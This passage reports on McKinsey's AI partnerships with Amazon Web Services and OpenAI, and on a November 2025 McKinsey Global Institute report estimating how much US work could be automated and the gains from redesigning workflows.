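McKinsey's newer partnerships are with companies that sell AI, such as Amazon and OpenAI, which are both still PAI Partners. In February 2026 McKinsey and Amazon Web Services launched a joint group to help organizations carry out large transformations, according to Consultancy.asia. McKinsey also works with OpenAI to put AI agents into clients' businesses. OpenAI's *McKinsey & Company*, a page in its partner directory, says the two will help clients "scale adoption with governance, evaluation, optimization, and value assurance".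 The page presents governance as part of getting a system to work across a company. It does not mention bias or inequality, the concerns Manyika raised in 2017, though it is only a short sales description. OpenAI gave McKinsey an award for "Enterprise Reinvention Leadership" at its 2026 partner summit.

McKinsey's research on AI and jobs has continued without PAI. *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a report that MGI published in November 2025, with Chui and Yee among its authors. Its authors estimated that the technology of the time could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. This figure refers to tasks, and they did not expect the same share of jobs to disappear. They expected most skills to remain relevant because more than 70% of the skills employers wanted were useful in both automatable and non-automatable work.

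MGI estimated that the US economy could gain about $2.9 trillion by 2030 if companies redesigned whole workflows instead of automating one task at a time. The Compendium's case studies had included similar advice about fitting AI into the way people already worked. Helping companies reorganize is a large part of McKinsey's business, so the firm would profit if they followed MGI's recommendation.
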